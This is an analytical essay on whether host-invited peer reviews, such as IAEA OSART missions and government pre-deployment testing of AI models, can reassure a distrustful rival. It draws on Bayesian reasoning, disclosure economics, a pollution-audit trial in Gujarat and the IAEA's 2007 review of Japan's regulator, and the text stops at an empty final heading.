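# Can invited peer review reassure a rival, or does it only improve practice?

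## What an invited review is and the two jobs it can do

An invited review is a review by outside experts, done at the host's request and within a scope the host has agreed to. The host is the state, power plant or company under review. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, has offered nuclear plants reviews by teams of foreign experts since 1982. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now give government testers and other outsiders access to their models on comparable terms.

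When an invited review ends in a favourable published report, the host's rivals may read it. A rival is a state that has reason to think the host may be hiding something and would suffer if that were true. The rival did not choose the reviewers, the questions or the date. Whether it should still think better of the host, or treat the report as a private matter between the host and its advisers, depends a good deal on how the review proceeded.

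### From request to follow-up

The IAEA's *OSART Guidelines* (2022) describe one such procedure almost hour by hour. OSART stands for Operational Safety Review Team, and an OSART mission compares the way a plant runs with the IAEA's safety standards. A mission happens only on request. The plant's operator applies through the national regulator or another government body, 18 to 24 months before its preferred date. The IAEA's brochure for governments, *Supporting Member States*, covers 17 review and advisory services, all of which run only when a state asks. The requesting state normally pays.

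Next, the team leader and deputy, both IAEA staff, hold a three-day meeting at the plant 12 to 18 months before the mission, where they agree with its managers which areas the team will cover. The guidelines list 14 areas, including maintenance, radiation protection and accident management. Ten form the core of a mission. Whether the team covers the others depends mostly on the plant's stage of life, though the host can ask for changes. At the same meeting, the leaders train the plant's staff in the review method and hand over the outlines that the reviewers will later fill in. The host may also send people to observe a mission elsewhere.

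Plant staff use those outlines to assess the plant, writing down where practice falls short of the standards and what they are doing about each gap. If the reviewers later agree that a gap is real and the plan for closing it is reasonable, the gap enters the report as a "self-identified issue". The host sends its material to the team at least a month before the visit. According to a short IAEA guide to the programme, the team has up to 16 experts, none of them a national of the host country. Each reviewer needs ten years in the nuclear field and five in a supervisory or managerial job in the area under review.

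The visit lasts about two and a half weeks. Reviewers read documents, interview staff and watch people work, giving priority to direct observation. Under the IAEA guidelines, interviews should be "open discussions and not interrogations". At four each afternoon, the reviewers go over the day's facts with their counterparts at the plant and try to agree on them. A member of the plant's staff is also invited to the team's own daily meeting.

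The team agrees its technical notes with the host before leaving. The team leader then turns the notes into a report, and the operator and the regulator comment on the draft. The report stays restricted for 90 days after submission, after which the IAEA lifts the restriction unless the state asks it not to.

A smaller team comes back 12 to 18 months after the visit, usually for four or five days, and grades the plant's progress on each issue as resolved, satisfactory or insufficient. If many issues are graded insufficient (the guidelines give the example of more than half, where there are ten or more issues), the IAEA recommends that the state invite it again in a year, so this further visit also depends on an invitation.

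Reviews of nuclear security, which concern theft and sabotage rather than accidents, follow much the same steps. *International Nuclear Security Peer Reviews* (Nilsson, Bernhard and Jorant, 2016) lists the steps of the IAEA's physical protection missions as a formal request, a preparatory meeting, the visit, a draft report, comments by the state, a final report and a follow-up. The main difference is that the IAEA treats the entire security report as highly sensitive, and the host decides whether anyone else may read any of it.

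The IAEA makes modest claims for these reviews. Its guidelines say an OSART mission is "neither a regulatory inspection, nor an audit against national regulatory requirements". The short IAEA guide calls it "a technical exchange of experiences and practices at the working level". An "Important note" in the IAEA brochure adds that reviewers look only at the area the state has requested, and that the state alone is responsible for nuclear safety and security.

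### Improvement and assurance

An invited review can do two jobs. The first is improvement, in which the host uses the review to find and correct weaknesses it wants fixed. The second is assurance, which here means a justified rise in an outsider's confidence that the host is not hiding a serious fault. The two jobs need different things, so a review that does the first doesn't automatically do the second, though people often talk as if it did.

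To improve practice, an invited review needs candour and a host that wants to change, and nearly every step of the OSART procedure supports one or the other. An engineer will probably admit more to a visiting colleague than to an official who can close the plant. The long notice gives staff time to find faults during their self-assessment and fix them before the team arrives. If they do, the plant is safer and the mission has worked, even though the reviewers never see those faults. Agreeing the facts each afternoon also helps, because managers who accept a finding are more likely to act on it.

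Assurance needs evidence that a dishonest host could not easily have produced. Plant managers who want to conceal a serious defect will have had the reviewers' outlines for a year or more. They can leave the defect out of the self-assessment, propose a scope that avoids it, and see the draft before anyone outside does. They might still fail, because experienced foreign reviewers who spend two weeks watching people work are hard to fool about what they watch, and a junior operator may mention what the managers left out. A clean report, one that records no serious fault, is therefore worth something. How much it should reassure a rival depends on how much harder it is for a dishonest host to get one than for an honest host, and the procedure's designers were not trying to make that difference large.

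Under the IAEA guidelines, an OSART mission aims to give the host country's regulator, operator and government an "objective and independent assessment". The stated objectives also cover other states, but the programme offers them information about good practices instead.

The two jobs sometimes conflict. Confidentiality encourages staff to speak freely but leaves outsiders with little information. Nilsson and colleagues find this conflict in the security missions. They regard confidence among neighbouring countries as an important aim of a broad review system and describe the missions as widely accepted for that purpose. Yet the press release after a mission usually gives the dates and the team leader's name but no findings. They conclude that outsiders learn nothing substantive from the system about how sound a country's security arrangements are.

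By October 2016 the IAEA had carried out 74 of these missions in 46 states. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had hosted them, and China had asked for one. That is an impressive list for so sensitive a subject, though the missions may be popular partly because hosts have to reveal so little.

Part of the conflict looks avoidable. Countries have to keep details of guards, alarms and response times at particular sites secret, but they can mostly be open about their laws and regulatory arrangements. The Netherlands, Hungary and Canada have published the review results on theirs. A published review of regulations might still not reassure a rival, who usually worries about what happens at the sites.

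### Inspection by right

The IAEA also runs a system meant to provide assurance, nuclear safeguards, which account for nuclear material so that inspectors can detect any diversion to weapons. Safeguards rest on inspection by right, meaning visits that a treaty or law entitles the inspector to make whether or not the host would choose them. States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972), the model text for their agreements, gives the agency a "right and obligation" to see that safeguards apply. The state keeps accounts of its material, and inspectors test them with their own measurements. The inspectors' technical conclusion is the amount of material unaccounted for in each area over a given period, with its margin of error.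 An IAEA booklet (1983) estimates that one explosive device takes about 8 kg of plutonium, so a reader can judge whether a discrepancy matters. It also says that independent verification lets a state demonstrate to other states that it is keeping its promises, a purpose missing from the OSART objectives. A plant can choose never to invite an OSART mission without triggering a report to the agency's Board of Governors. If a state keeps refusing safeguards inspectors or blocks their access, however, the Director General must tell the Board that the agency cannot verify the absence of diversion, and the Board may then use the sanctions in the agency's statute.

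Safeguards are a useful standard of comparison for invited review, but a rival can reasonably doubt their results too, even though inspectors have a legal right of entry. The inspected state has a say in which individuals inspect it, and it can leave the treaty on three months' notice. In June 1981 Israel attacked a nuclear research centre in Iraq, a treaty member that the IAEA judged to be meeting its safeguards obligations. Whatever Israel's other motives, the inspections had not reassured it enough. The original agreements also centred on material the state had declared. The later Additional Protocol entitles inspectors to visit certain locations selectively to assure the absence of undeclared material, according to *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540*, a training page from PNNL, an American national laboratory. Opinions of the whole system differ. The IAEA (2015) speaks of "credible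 assurances", while Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, finds "scant evidence" that the agency has prevented diversion in a timely manner.

### Why the question has reached AI

The two kinds of reviewer that matter most in AI are AI institutes and embedded evaluators. An AI institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is a government body that tests advanced AI models. Some of this work is pre-deployment testing, which happens before the public can use a model. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to its internal systems. Reviews by either kind are invited reviews when the reviewers need the developer's consent for what they see.

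When an American institute tests an American company's model, the reviewer and the host come from the same state, one that a Chinese reader of the report has reason to distrust. Nuclear missions avoid this complication because an OSART team contains nobody from the host country.

The United States and China are now real examples of that reader. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that analysts interviewed after the September 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping described AI that escapes human control as a threat to both countries, though they disagreed about how likely it is. They also expected rivalry to limit cooperation. The article also reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, pointed to the danger that Chinese companies might pull ahead when he announced a precautionary slowdown. Each side can sustain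 restraint more easily if it can believe what it hears about the other.

The two governments have since begun to exchange commitments. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they expected to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that ten days later he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The military commitment is easy to make but hard for the other side to check from outside.

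A right to inspect would be the obvious way to check such promises, but it does not look likely soon. At the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, Xi urged safety coordination while Trump opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). If Trump's position holds, each government will learn about the safety of the other's AI only from its own intelligence services or from reviews that someone on the other side agreed to.

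### Three doubts

A rival has three main reasons to discount an invited review, the most basic of which is self-selection. The host chooses whether to have a review, when, and on what, so the cases reviewers see are unlikely to be typical. A state with one excellent plant and one bad one can invite reviewers only to the excellent one, without lying to them about anything.

Confidentiality adds to the difficulty because it hides criticism more than praise. The IAEA publishes the good practices from an OSART mission immediately, but it withholds the recommendations for at least 90 days and keeps them restricted if the state objects. A rival who reads only the public findings will therefore get too favorable a picture, even though each finding is accurate.

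The last doubt is that the review itself carries no penalty. Even if the reviewers find a serious problem and the report is published, a rival cannot assume that the host will fix it. A rival also learns less about the host from an invitation when a bad result would do the host little harm. Penalties would make the invitation stronger evidence, but they would also give the host's staff a reason to be less candid with the reviewers, and improvement depends on that candour.

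## When a rival should believe a review it did not order

A clean report should reassure a rival only to the extent that a host with no serious fault is more likely to get one than a host hiding a serious fault. If almost every host in both groups would get a clean report, the rival learns almost nothing from it, however good the reviewers were.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns this into arithmetic. Write C for "the host is concealing a serious fault" and S for "the host is sound". Then:

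P(C | clean) = P(clean | C) × P(C) ÷ [P(clean | C) × P(C) + P(clean | S) × P(S)]

P(C) is the rival's suspicion before reading the report, and P(clean | C) is the share of concealing hosts that would get a clean report. The left-hand side is the suspicion the rival should have after reading it.

### A worked example

Suppose the rival thinks there is a 50% chance that the host is concealing something, and that 95% of sound hosts and 80% of concealing hosts would get a clean report. With 100 hosts of each kind, 80 of the 175 clean reports, or about 46%, would go to concealing hosts. A clean report would therefore lower the rival's estimate by only about four percentage points.

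If the review were tougher and only 10% of concealing hosts passed, 10 of the 105 clean reports would belong to concealing hosts, and the rival would put the chance of concealment at about 10%. Sound hosts would pass as often as before, so the entire gain comes from making a clean report harder to get dishonestly.

A rival who starts at 90% ends at 88% after the weak review and 49% after the tough one, so even good evidence leaves a very suspicious reader undecided. But each review is equally strong evidence for both rivals. Its strength is the ratio between the two chances, about 1.2 to 1 for the weak review and 9.5 to 1 for the tough one. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, built a theory of favourable evidence on this ratio. He calls a signal "neutral" if it is equally likely whatever the truth is, which leaves every reader's belief unchanged. Two states that disagree about a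 host can therefore agree about how much a report should count if they agree on the chances, but often they won't. A rival who starts at 50% and thinks the reviewers would pass anybody will put both chances at 95% and stay at 50%.

All these percentages are invented. Measuring them for states would be very hard, because nobody knows which of the reviewed states were successfully hiding something.

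### Why an adverse report can count for more

The same weak review can produce strong evidence if the result is bad. With the first set of numbers, 5% of sound hosts and 20% of concealing hosts get an adverse report, so a rival who reads one should raise its estimate that the host is concealing from 50% to 80%. A clean report would lower that estimate only to 46%.

A clean report moves the rival less than an adverse one because clean reports are so common. Seven hosts in eight get one in this example. Suppose the host has so much influence over the text that only 1% of sound hosts and 5% of concealing hosts ever receive an adverse report. A clean report then lowers the rival's estimate that the host is concealing something only from 50% to 49%, while an adverse one still raises it to 83%. In the adverse case, the reviewers recorded a serious fault even though the host chose the scope, had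 a year to prepare and commented on the draft.

An adverse report is good evidence of a fault, but it doesn't show that anyone concealed it. An honest host may not have known about the fault, and some managers may even want a critical finding because it helps them get money for repairs. The calculations above leave out such hosts, and the more of them there are, the less a rival can infer about honesty from an adverse report.

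### What the three doubts do to the numbers

Self-selection mainly raises the concealing host's chance of a clean report. Suppose the reviewers in the tough review are as skilled as before, but a concealing host keeps its fault outside the agreed scope half the time, and then does as well as a sound host would. Its chance of a clean report rises from 10% to about 53%. A rival who initially put the chance of concealment at 50% would now put it at 36% after a clean report.

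Confidentiality lets the host see review results before choosing which to publish. If a concealing host goes through three tough reviews in private, each with an independent 10% chance of a clean result, it has a 27% chance of getting at least one clean report to publish. A rival that sees one clean report should then put the chance that the host is concealing something at about 21%. If it doesn't know about the other two reviews, it will put that chance at 10% and be too trusting.

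Without a penalty, concealing hosts can invite reviewers about as readily as sound ones, so the invitation is neutral in Milgrom's sense and should not change the rival's belief. A penalty will deter some of them. Suppose 60% of sound hosts but only 30% of concealing hosts would then invite even the weak review. The invitation and a clean report together would lower the rival's estimate of the chance that the host is concealing something from 50% to about 30%, mostly because of the invitation.

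The host's choice of review may be a further clue. Using the numbers above, a host that knows it is sound can expect the rival to put the chance of concealment at 47% on average after the weak review and 14% after the tough one. A concealing host can expect 53% and 86%. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, prove a general result that, roughly, when two parties start with different beliefs, each expects a more informative test to bring the other's belief closer to its own. A sound host that wants to be trusted should therefore prefer the tougher review, and if it picks the weak one, the rival can reasonably ask why.

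### The argument that silence gives the host away

The best argument for expecting voluntary review to work is what economists call unraveling. In its strong form, hosts have to open up because everyone will assume the worst about those that don't, so the rival needs no right to inspect.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains it with a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. He can say as much or as little as he likes, but whatever he says must be true. If he says nothing, buyers can conclude that the box is empty, because if it held any apples he would have said so and got a better price. If he says "at least six", they can conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven". Since buyers assume the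 worst about whatever he leaves out, he does best by stating the exact number.

The result is surprising because the seller in Grossman's model is a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again, so he has no competitors to expose him and no reputation to protect. Milgrom reached the same conclusion for a salesman with several pieces of data about his product. The buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" about anything the salesman leaves out, and the salesman responds by showing everything.

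If no host accepted a tough review, rivals would treat every host as average, so the hosts that are better than average would gain by accepting one. That would lower the average among the remaining hosts, and the best of them would then gain by accepting too. This would continue until only the worst host had not accepted a review, and everyone would be able to infer that it was the worst.

I think the argument is strong where its conditions hold, but they are strict. Grossman assumes that a disclosure, such as the weight of a diamond, takes almost no money or effort to make or check. He contrasts this with a doctor who wants patients to know about his contribution to the study of ulcers, which might take four years of medical training to explain. The doctor can say that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world, but nobody can check that. Much of what a host wants a rival to believe, such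 as that its managers take safety seriously, is closer to the doctor's claim than to the diamond's weight.

Milgrom also points out that his buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". A rival would find it hard to verify that statement from another state.

He then studies a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's many data points. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer concludes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. This is quite close to a host choosing the scope of its own review. If a state has 20 plants and invites reviewers to three, a rival that knows the total should assume that the other 17 are no better than the worst of the three. The rival still doesn't know how bad those 17 could be, which is what worries it.

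### Why sound hosts sometimes stay silent

Unraveling stops if silence has an innocent explanation. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the company's share price but not its future earnings. One explanation is that investors can't be sure the manager has a forecast to release.

In the apple example, suppose one seller in four has never counted his apples and has no way to prove it. Those sellers have to stay silent, and their boxes hold 50 apples on average. A seller who has counted and found only 20 can now keep quiet and pass for one of them. In the end, sellers who counted fewer than about 33 apples leave their boxes unlabelled, while a seller with 60 still does better by labelling his. The counted boxes left unlabelled make up a quarter of all boxes and hold about 17 apples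 on average. Together with the uncounted quarter, they bring the average unlabelled box to about 33. Buyers correctly mark unlabelled boxes down to that average, but a seller with 20 apples still gets the price of 33 by saying nothing.

A rival is usually in the position of these buyers. It may not know whether the host has an unpublished review, whether the host's engineers have ever tested for the fault, or whether the host could open a site without exposing something unrelated. Each sound host with nothing to show makes it somewhat harder for the rival to tell which hosts are withholding something.

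A host has more trouble hiding a bad report when outsiders know more about what it has received. In a later paper, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye looks at investors who may find out whether a firm has received information. The more likely they are to find out, the worse the news has to be before the firm withholds it. This suggests that a public list of completed reviews would help a rival even if the reports stayed secret, since a host could no longer pretend that a report didn't exist.

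The cost of disclosure has a similar effect, as Robert Verrecchia showed with a model in 1983. Suppose again that all the sellers have counted, but proving the number costs as much as ten apples. If boxes with fewer than 20 apples go unlabelled, an unlabelled box holds ten on average. A seller with exactly 20 then gets the price of ten apples whether or not he labels his box, and anyone with fewer does better by staying silent. If proof costs as much as 30 apples, the cut-off rises to 60, so even some sellers with better-than-average boxes stay silent. At a cost of 50 or more, nobody labels a box.

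A state that discloses a review also risks revealing useful information to an adversary, such as how guards protect a site. A rival should therefore infer less from silence about a weapons laboratory than from silence about a civilian power station, because even a well-run laboratory has strong reasons for secrecy. Grossman's seller always wants the buyer to think there are more apples in the box, but some states don't want to reassure a rival at all and may prefer that it overestimate what they can do.

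Real people may be less suspicious than the theory requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* with a simple game in which a sender could reveal private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of what senders withheld, at least without repeated feedback. On average, senders predicted receivers' behaviour accurately, and their predictions were strongly related to how much they withheld.

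It's hard to say how this carries over to governments. Intelligence analysts are supposed to be suspicious, so a rival state may well make the opposite mistake and treat innocent silence as a sign of guilt. But states rarely get the repeated feedback that might correct either error, because they seldom find out what a silent state was hiding. The receivers in the experiment may be a better guide to how the press and the public react to an unpublished report. If a host cares mostly about those audiences, keeping quiet could be a good strategy.

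### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Grossman and Milgrom both assume that whatever the seller discloses is true. An invited review is supposed to ensure this, but reviewers have their own interests. The best evidence on how much those interests matter comes from a randomised trial of environmental audits that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports the results.

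Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. The plant chose and paid the auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants and sent the report to the plant and the regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications, had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for inaccurate reports. Yet some were probably not taking all the measurements. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, and textile plants made up most of the sample.

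The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions over two years. The researchers picked about half of them at random for a new arrangement, in which:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks. The paper calls these visits backchecks.
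- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the backchecks best got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate got 35,000.

The other plants kept choosing and paying their auditors. Towards the end, the researchers also sent the same engineers to a sample of these plants without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare reported pollution with independent measurements under both systems.

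Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for suspended particulates, an air pollutant, but the engineers found 59% of readings over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' figures fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the engineers' figures. Apparently the auditors were making up numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

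The table covers all the pollutants together. The first two rows follow from the published estimates. The last two require further arithmetic and are minimums, because they assume that no auditor failed a reading that was within the limit.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Assigned auditor, central pay, backchecks |
|---|---|---|
| Readings truly within the limit | 56% | 62% |
| Readings the auditor reported as within the limit | 85% | 67% |
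| Over-limit readings that auditors passed | 65% | 14% |
| Passed readings that were really over the limit | 34% | 8% |

The third row is P(clean | C), which determines how much a clean report should reassure anyone. Under the old system, a regulator who knew nothing else about a reading would have put the chance of a violation at 44%, and a clean audit should have lowered this only to 34%. Under the new system, a clean audit lowered it from about 38% to 8%. This difference is close to the one between the weak and tough reviews in the invented example.

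Overall, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, but auditors under the new system still reported suspiciously many particulate readings just below the limit.

Better auditors don't seem to explain the change. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants to which the researchers had assigned them than at the plants that could replace them. I find this the most striking result in the paper, because each firm's competence and character were presumably the same under both systems.

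Average pollution from the plants also fell under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in water pollutants. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues connect this with how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where it found pollution above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases just over the limit. Truthful reports therefore put the dirtiest plants at much greater risk of these penalties.

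The trial can't separate the effects of the package's parts, because the treated plants got all of them together. There are hints that accuracy pay and backchecks each mattered. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began in the second year, and there is tentative evidence that auditors in the old system became more accurate after a backcheck at one of their plants. Random assignment would probably do little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring, and without checks, auditors could return extra pay to the client as a kickback. Duflo and colleagues also warn that two years is short, and that the engineers might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

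About 30% of the plants submitted no audit in any given year, although the law allowed the regulator to close them for it. The new system did not significantly change that share, and the results suggest that under the old system especially dirty plants tended not to submit. So self-selection persisted even in a compulsory scheme. Unraveling should have made those plants stand out, but some of the plants that submitted nothing had closed, changed products, or previously been judged ineligible by the regulator. Dye's argument depends on roughly this kind of innocent explanation.

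### How far the result carries over to states

The warning about safeguards that exist only on paper is the part that should carry over. Gujarat had qualification rules, rotation and the threat of losing a licence, yet plants with readings over the limit still usually got clean reports. A rival has good reason to ask who chose the reviewers, who pays them and who could show that they were wrong before it asks how distinguished they are.

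The trial's exact numbers should not be applied to IAEA reviews. Gujarat's auditors were small firms competing for customers, and a lenient one got more work. A country hosting an IAEA team can't choose the most lenient of hundreds of teams. The team's members may be lenient for other reasons, including professional ties, but the trial did not measure those.

Pollution is also unusually easy to check. A second engineer can go to the same chimney ten days later and repeat the measurement. Reviewers who judge how a control room handles an emergency have no such simple measurement to repeat, and two honest teams could disagree. Backchecks would catch fewer false reports there, and some reviewers might be punished for accurate ones.

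A bigger difference is that the Gujarat reform tested a remedy for only one of the two ways a concealing host can get a clean report. It addressed reviewers who see a fault and keep quiet, but not reviewers who never see it. The engineers measured the same pollutants at the same places as the auditors, so both would have missed a hidden pipe somewhere else. Both systems also scheduled audit visits in advance, which gave plants a chance to turn on their pollution controls for the day. States with something to hide have far more room for this kind of concealment than a textile factory does, and even honest reviewers can't report a fault at a site the host never shows them.

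Finally, the reform depended on a regulator that could assign auditors and penalise plants. No authority has such power over two rival states, but they could copy some of the reform by consent. A host could let someone else draw its reviewers by lot from a list the rival had accepted, pay them through a common fund and allow a second team to repeat part of the review unannounced. A host with something to hide would have more to lose from those terms than a sound one, so a rival could learn something just from seeing a host accept them.

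## Safety missions to nuclear plants by the International Atomic Energy Agency

OSART missions already have some of the safeguards that worked in Gujarat. The host usually pays for the mission, but the IAEA recruits the reviewers, so a plant can't pick lenient ones. IAEA guidelines also bar anyone with a conflict of interest. The missions lack backchecks, in which a second team arrives unannounced to repeat part of the review. The follow-up team normally consists of the leaders and one to four of the original reviewers.

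### How an observation becomes a finding

Reviewers build each finding from facts they collect at the plant. They group the facts that point to a common weakness, describe that weakness in one sentence, explain how it could affect safety and cite the relevant paragraph of the IAEA's safety standards. At least one of the facts must concern performance rather than paperwork. If reviewers watched several crews start a job without opening the written procedure, the finding would probably be about how the plant supervises the use of procedures, and it would not identify the crews.

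If a weakness matters enough for safety, the reviewers end the finding with a recommendation, which states what the plant "should" achieve. For a less important weakness, they make a suggestion, which states what the plant "should consider". Both describe the result the reviewers want and leave the method to the plant.

The IAEA says that OSART missions do not attempt to evaluate a plant's overall safety performance, so they give no overall grade. This makes the results hard for a rival to interpret, because a report with eight recommendations and six suggestions is neither clearly good nor clearly bad. The most serious problem behind the eight recommendations might be a minor lapse in training or a serious weakness in emergency arrangements, and a reader needs some engineering knowledge to tell which.

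The guidelines also allow reviewers to base findings only on the IAEA's safety standards, not on its many other technical publications. Security is out of scope except where it interferes with safety.

Reviewers usually spend more than half of their time in the field, according to the IAEA's 2022 brochure *Operational Safety Review Team (OSART)*. That makes it hard for a plant to stage everything they see. But they arrange interviews with their counterparts in advance, and the guidelines include the instruction "Do not provoke or criticise the senior management". This advice suits a visitor who wants engineers to talk freely and managers to accept the findings, but not one trying to discover what the senior managers are hiding.

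### What outsiders can read

The host comments on the draft report, but the guidelines don't give it the right to remove material before others read the report. The host's government can, however, extend the 90-day restriction on the whole report without giving a reason, and the guidelines set no date on which the restriction must end.

According to the IAEA's *What happens after an OSART mission?*, many hosts choose to publish their reports on their own websites. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant, has published the IAEA's *Report of the Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) Mission* (2015) on another of its plants, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa.

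The IAEA publishes the number of missions each country has hosted, so outsiders can at least find out that missions have happened. This gives a rival something close to the public list of reviews that Dye's work points to. The IAEA's database of mission results is less useful to a rival, because it contains only reports that are no longer restricted and the agency shares it on request with people in the nuclear industry.

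### What the follow-up figures measure

The IAEA's main evidence that the missions work comes from the follow-up visits. Its analysis of 35 visits from 2012 to 2018 found that plants had resolved, or were making satisfactory progress on, over 95% of the findings. The agency's brochure gives a figure of over 97% for 93 visits from 2001 to 2018.

These results support the use of peer review to improve practice. They suggest that operators who invite reviewers usually act on the recommendations, and that some do more than the reviewers asked. Dan Bigu, a senior manager at Romania's Cernavoda plant, told the IAEA that his staff sometimes went beyond the scope of the recommendations.

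However, "satisfactory progress" is a fairly generous grade. A plant can earn it with a budget and a training plan, if these make the reviewers highly confident that the plant will solve the problem within a reasonable time. A temporary or informal fix can also qualify. Both headline figures combine such cases with problems that plants have fully resolved.

The rate might also be high partly because the host and the team agree on the findings before the team leaves. Reviewers who want that agreement may avoid asking for changes the host would never make. Without a comparison group, it's impossible to know how many of the repairs would have happened anyway.

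The figures leave out plants that never received a follow-up. By May 2022 the IAEA had carried out 213 missions but only 156 follow-up visits. Much of the gap may exist because follow-ups became standard only in 1989 and some recent hosts were not yet due for one. But a host that has done nothing since the mission can also avoid a bad grade by not inviting the team back.

A rival could not learn much about concealment from these figures, even if the rate were 100%. A host hiding a serious fault has good reason to fix the faults that reviewers did find, since the fixes are relatively cheap and make it look cooperative. It would probably score about as well as a sound host, so the score is close to neutral in Milgrom's sense. The follow-up team is also unlikely to discover the hidden fault, because its job is to check the old findings and it raises new ones only in exceptional cases. The figures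 don't cover areas that the host and the IAEA left out of the original scope, or plants that have never invited a mission.

### Who invites the reviewers

The 213 missions went to 119 plants in 37 countries. France, Ukraine, China, Russia and the Czech Republic have hosted about two fifths of the missions, while eight countries have hosted only one each. The table shows a selection from the IAEA's list as of May 2022.

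| Country | Missions | Follow-up visits | Most recent mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 34 | 28 | 2021 |
| Ukraine | 14 | 9 | 2009 |
| China | 13 | 10 | 2019 |
| Russia | 12 | 10 | 2021 |
| United States | 9 | 7 | 2019 |
| Japan | 6 | 5 | 2015 |
| South Korea | 6 | 3 | 2007 |
| Argentina | 1 | 1 | 1997 |
| India | 1 | 1 | 2012 |
| Iran | 1 | 0 | 2018 |

The United States has more reactors than any other country, but France has hosted nearly four times as many missions. South Korea hosted the first OSART mission, in August 1983, but had not hosted one for 15 years when the IAEA compiled the list.

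A rival should be careful about treating a low number of missions as a sign of guilt. Operators also review one another through their own associations, so a country with few OSART missions may still get plenty of outside criticism. The totals also combine several kinds of mission. Ukraine's total, for example, includes expert visits to Soviet-designed reactors. Belarus's only mission, in 2019, took place before its new plant began operating.

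A long record like France's is probably more informative than a single visit, because a country that invites reviewers nearly every year has fewer chances to wait until everything looks good. But the government and the operator still choose which plant the reviewers visit.

### The 2007 review of Japan's regulator

The IAEA also reviews the national bodies that regulate nuclear plants. Japan invited one of these reviews in 2007, less than four years before the Fukushima accident, so we can compare what the reviewers wrote with what investigators later concluded about the same regulator.

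The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) reports the results of a review that mainly covered the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which regulated the country's power plants. Ten experts from nine countries spent six days in Japan, after a preparatory visit in February. The head of the French regulator led the team, which included experts from China and South Korea. Such a review can therefore give a neighbour's nationals a close look at the host, although they work for the IAEA team and not for their own governments.

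Japan asked for a review of how it regulated power plants, but left radiation protection out of the request. Emergency preparedness was an available topic, but the team did not include it in the eight areas it covered.

The reviewers found a comprehensive legal framework, praised NISA's "open, transparent and learning attitude" and commended Japan for updating its laws after incidents. Their first recommendation was that Japan clarify how NISA's role differed from that of the Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate body that advised the government and checked NISA's licensing work. In particular, it was unclear which of them should write the safety guides.

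The IAEA team was much gentler about NISA's independence. The government had put NISA inside the economy ministry and attached it to the ministry's energy agency, and both promoted nuclear power. IAEA standards require a regulator to be effectively independent of any body that promotes nuclear power. The team concluded that NISA met this requirement, noting that the law obliged the minister to put safety ahead of promotion if the two conflicted. It suggested only that future legislation might make the independence clearer.

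A distrustful reader could have found reasons for doubt in the same report. The minister signed the licences. Some of NISA's staff had joined the ministry straight from university and expected to move between its departments throughout their careers, including those outside NISA. The reviewers discussed this rotation mostly as a threat to expertise, but it also meant a regulator's next job could be elsewhere in the ministry, which promoted the industry.

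Another weakness that looks important in hindsight was the limit on inspectors' powers. NISA's inspectors could enter a plant at any time, but the law let them carry out inspections, interview people and request certain information only during set periods. At other times they sometimes depended on a "gentlemen's agreement" with the operator. The team recommended that they be allowed to inspect at any time.

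The other weakness was that Japan had no legal rules on accidents more severe than those a plant is designed to withstand, because it considered its plants safe enough already. Operators took precautions voluntarily. Here the team made only a suggestion, that NISA continue developing its approach.

The team's summary lists five high-priority matters. These include the division of roles with the Nuclear Safety Commission but not inspectors' powers, severe accidents or NISA's independence, so someone who read only the summary would have missed most of what later mattered.

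### What Japan did, and what investigators found

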